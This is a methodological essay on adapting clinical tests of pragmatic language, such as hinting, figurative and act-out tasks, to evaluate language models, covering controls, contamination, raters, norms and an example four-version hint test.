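In the Hinting Task, the examiner gives a second, clearer hint when the first answer is wrong. In an example from *Measuring mentalizing* (Klein, Springfield and colleagues, 2020), Patsy gets off a train with three heavy suitcases and says to John, who is behind her, "Gosh! These suitcases are a nuisance." A participant who understands what Patsy wants from the first hint earns two points, one who needs the second hint earns one, and one who still misses it earns none. The task has ten stories, so the maximum score is 20.

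This method is useful because it distinguishes a model that needs a little help from one that doesn't understand at all. But the total score can hide that difference. A model that understood five hints immediately and missed the other five would score ten, and so would a model that needed the second hint every time. Researchers should report the answers before and after the second hint separately.

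The rule for giving the second hint also has to change. If the hint follows only wrong answers, the model can infer that its first answer was wrong and may switch to the other reading for that reason alone. Giving the hint after every answer, including in control stories, removes this signal. It also shows whether a model abandons right answers when asked again.

Examiners may read the story aloud as often as a patient needs. *"Cool" and "Hot" Executive Functions* explains that this reduces the effect of poor memory or comprehension. Models don't need the repetition because the story stays in the chat.

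### Control items and act-out tasks

Control items can be used on models unchanged, but the clinical tests have few, so researchers often have to write their own. In the first figurative task of the APACS, for example, the literal answer is always wrong. The best control puts the same remark and the same objects in a situation where the speaker means the remark literally. If a heater appears only in the stories that call for turning it on, a model can answer correctly from the word "heater" alone.

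Researchers should score the two versions of each item as a pair, which a model passes only if it gets both right. A model that treats every remark as a request would then pass no pairs, and one that picks between the two readings at random would pass a quarter of them on average. Researchers should also test the literal versions, which serve as controls, on people, because a remark its writer meant literally may still sound like a request to others.

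In an act-out task for a model, software tools replace the coloured shapes or the objects on a table. The model might have tools to switch on a device, read a sensor or send a message, and the researchers score what it does with them. They should not give the model credit for saying "I've turned on the heater" unless it used the switch.

In such a task, a model may understand a hint but fail to operate the software, so it should also receive a direct command for the same action, a check that tests with people rarely need. If it can't carry out "Turn on the heater", its response to the hint can't be used to judge whether it inferred the intent.

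### Parallel forms and training data

Parallel forms are two versions of a test with different items of the same kind and difficulty. Clinicians use them so that patients don't score higher on a retest just by remembering the answers. In the training study *Enhancing Pragmatic Communication in Healthy Aging*, participants took Form A of a 68-item ABaCo before the training, Form B straight afterwards and Form A again at follow-up.

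New test items help to detect answers that a model learned from its training data. If a model does much better on the published form of a test than on an unpublished one, the published items were probably in its training data. This inference works only if the two forms are equally hard, which researchers have to check by testing people. When Strachan and colleagues wrote new faux pas stories, people scored slightly higher on them than on the originals, while GPT-3.5 scored lower. On new hinting items, both people and Llama 2 scored higher. Without the human scores, a researcher could have mistaken differences in difficulty for signs of memorisation or its absence.

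Two forms of a test can have nearly equal averages and still give the same person different scores. Seventy-nine people took both forms of APACS Brief and averaged 0.83 and 0.84 out of 1, but their two scores correlated at only *r* = 0.48. A difference of a few points between one model's scores on two such short forms is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 21 models knew four published questionnaires on personality, values and morality. In one task, the models had to supply the hidden key word of each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". GPT-5 supplied the correct word 79% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with an average of 39% for all the models.

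Han and colleagues also treat models' ability to identify which trait an item measures, and to choose answers that produce a requested score, as evidence of contamination. This evidence is weaker, because anyone who understands the word "reserved" could do both without having seen the questionnaire. When the researchers gave models only the questionnaire's name and an item's number, the average model's reconstruction of the item was no closer to the original than a plain definition of the trait. GPT-5's reconstructions were clearly closer.

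None of the four questionnaires tests pragmatics, but the missing-word method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could remove "nuisance" from Patsy's remark and see whether a model restores that exact word more often than it guesses the corresponding words in new stories. The risk is probably greatest for widely available tests, since Han and colleagues found the most contamination in the most popular questionnaires. Bischetti and colleagues distribute APACS Brief free, with its manual and scoring sheets, which is good for clinics but makes the test less useful for testing future models.

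### Repeated testing

Clinicians repeat a test to find out whether people's scores are stable. When 19 healthy people took the APACS twice, two weeks apart, their two scores correlated at between 0.74 and 0.94 on five of the tasks but at only 0.19 on the story task. Arcara and Bambini attribute the low correlation to practice and to nearly perfect scores, which differ little between people. On an easy test, the strongest models would also have nearly perfect scores that differ little.

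Practice is not a concern if each test starts in a new chat with any memory feature turned off, because the model doesn't remember earlier sessions. Researchers still need to repeat each question, since a model can answer it differently each time. They should also vary the order of items, because GPT-3.5 missed more irony early in a chat than later. If weeks pass between sessions, they need to record the exact version, as the company may have replaced the model.

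Consistent answers across chats do not make a test valid. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models? (2025)* restates the standard rule that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, Llama 2's faux pas scores were consistently high largely because of a bias.

### Human and automatic raters

Open answers need raters, and using two independent raters works as well for models as for patients. For the ABaCo norms, two people scored video recordings without knowing the aims of the study. Similarly, people rating models' answers should not know which model wrote each one. Hiding whether a person or a model wrote an answer is harder, because models tend to write longer answers.

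The raters also need to use the same criteria. Klein and colleagues scored answers to the Hinting Task under the original rules and again under stricter ones. For example, an answer that Patsy wanted help was enough under the original rules, but under the stricter rules it also had to say that she wanted John to help. The same answers from healthy people averaged 17.9 out of 20 under the original rules and 16.0 under the stricter ones, so a difference of nearly ten percentage points between two studies can come from the scoring alone.

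Models are much cheaper raters than clinicians, but the evidence for trusting them is mixed. *Large Language Models as Coders of Pragmatic Competence in Healthy Aging* (Boldi, Gabbatore and Bosco, 2025) used GPT-4o to score ABaCo answers from ten healthy older adults. GPT-4o agreed with expert raters on 89.1% of 2,025 scores.

Most of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because healthy people get most items right. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.491, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The level of chance agreement, *c*, follows from its definition:

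(0.891 − *c*) / (1 − *c*) = 0.491, so *c* ≈ 0.79

If GPT-4o and the experts accepted about the same share of answers, each accepted about 88%. A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would then have agreed with the experts about 88% of the time, only about one percentage point less than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's mistakes also followed a pattern. It identified commands where the experts saw none, and it missed deceit that they had recognised. If it rated another model's answers in the same way, its errors would make that model appear better at commands and worse at deceit than it was.

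Boldi and colleagues suggest that missing tone and gesture made the commands harder to judge, although they had already excluded items that depended only on these cues. They acknowledge that they reached this explanation after seeing the results. The explanation fits deceit less well because, as they note, the outward signs of lying are often weak. They tested only one prompt, so a different wording might have reduced the errors. They recommend GPT-4o only as a second rater under human supervision. This seems right, because recognising wrong answers matters most with patients, and the healthy participants gave few wrong answers, so the study had few chances to test this ability.

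The TAB has a different problem, which is that the experts themselves hardly agreed. Two or three speech-language pathologists rated each of 82 texts for the 19 features, and Roll and colleagues compared the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the majority view. The result depends on how they averaged the features:

| Average kappa | Between experts | Gemini and the experts' majority |
|---|---|---|
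| Weighted by how often each feature occurred | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| Only features that occurred | 0.215 | 0.381 |
| All features equally | 0.061 | 0.794 |

The bottom row is misleading because Gemini got full marks for features that never occurred and that it never reported. Roll and colleagues reasonably prefer the top row and conclude that Gemini is about as reliable as an expert. But both figures are low, so matching an expert is not a strong reason to use Gemini. When experts disagree this much, their majority view is a poor standard for judging any rater. The raters would first need clearer definitions and more examples.

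### Norms and cut-offs

A norm shows how a comparable group of healthy people scored. Angeleri and colleagues based their ABaCo norms on 442 Italians, grouped by age and education. People aged 55 to 74 with five years of schooling averaged 0.87 out of 1. Those aged 15 to 34 with 17 years of schooling averaged 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A score of 0.87 is therefore average in the first group but very low in the second.

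A model has no age or years of schooling, so neither group is the right comparison. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares using human norms on models to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

Researchers can report that a model answered more or fewer items correctly than a group of people did, but a score below the cut-off does not show that the model is impaired. A score above the cut-off also means little on a test as easy as the APACS.

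### The same score from a different process

Nobody can assume that a patient and a model with the same score reached it in the same way, but statisticians can test part of this assumption. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of an ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues give the definition in symbols:

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

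Here *X* is the set of item scores, *ξ* the ability, *g* the group, and *F* the probability distribution of the scores. Suppose a patient and a model both get 10 of the 15 expressions right in the first figurative task. If patients at that level tend to miss new metaphors and models tend to miss proverbs, the items work differently for the two groups, so the equal totals are not comparable.

Arcara and Bambini found that healthy people's scores on the APACS tasks mostly reflected two factors, one linked to figurative language and the other to humour. Researchers could test whether models' scores group in the same way, but they would need a large sample of different models; repeated chats with one model would not help. The same grouping would not prove that models and people use the same processes, but a clear difference would be a good reason not to compare their total scores.

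In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) raises a related objection to the theories behind such tests. Research on models' pragmatics mostly follows Grice, whose assumptions about human speakers may not suit a system built to predict words. Gvoždiak prefers probabilistic accounts of interpretation.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop separate ones. Their argument is convincing against applying human norms to models and against claiming that a model has a human trait. It is less convincing against methods such as control items and graded cues, which compare a model's answers in one situation with its answers in another. These comparisons don't require a human reference population or an assumption that models and people reach their answers by the same process.

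### One hint in four versions

The methods that carry over can be combined in a small test. Nadia is working in an office, and Tom is standing next to a heater, which is off. Nadia says, "It's cold in here." The versions are:

- **Request.** Nadia has been at her desk for an hour and looks over at Tom as she speaks. The model answers an open question: "What, if anything, does Nadia want Tom to do?" She wants him to turn on the heater.
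- **Literal control.** Tom has just repaired the air conditioning and has asked Nadia to tell him whether it is cooling the room. The remark, the heater and the question are the same, but Nadia is only answering him.
- **Cued.** After its answer to either story, the model gets a second question: "Is it more likely that Nadia wants Tom to do something about the cold, or that she does not?" It then gets one more fact. In the request story, Nadia adds, "You're right next to the heater." In the control story, she adds, "So the repair worked."
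- **Acted out.** The model runs the building's heating and can read the temperature, switch the heater on or send a message. Nadia writes to it, "It's cold in here." In a control run, the model has first received a record showing that a technician asked her to report whether the cooling works. In another run, she simply writes, "Please turn on the heater."

Four kinds of failure produce different patterns:

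| | Request | Literal control | After the second question | Acted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed inference | "She is describing the room" | right | still misses the request | leaves the heater off |
| Over-reading | right | "Turn on the heater" | still sees a request in the control | turns the heater on in the control too |
| Reluctance to commit | "It is unclear" | right or "unclear" | right in both stories | asks, or leaves the heater off |
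| Failure to act | right | right | right in both stories | leaves the heater off, but obeys the direct command |

The second question adds no facts about Nadia, so a model that answers correctly only after it had probably already made the inference, like GPT-4 with the faux pas stories. If a model needs the remark about the heater, it had not made the inference, and a correct answer after the remark shows little because Nadia has almost named the action.

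In the acted-out version, the response "Shall I turn on the heater?" should have its own category. A model that asks this has understood the hint, but it hardly needs to ask, because the heater can easily be turned off again.

Classifying a model takes more than one hint, because its answer to a single hint might depend on something specific to heaters. With 20 different hints, a model that picked between the two readings at random would pass an average of five of the 20 request–control pairs, and it would pass ten or more only about 1.4% of the time. Each version should run in several new chats, and two raters should score the open-ended answers without knowing which model gave them. People should answer the same items, and at least half of the hints should stay unpublished.

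A model will probably show different patterns on different hints, so the useful result is a count of each kind of failure.
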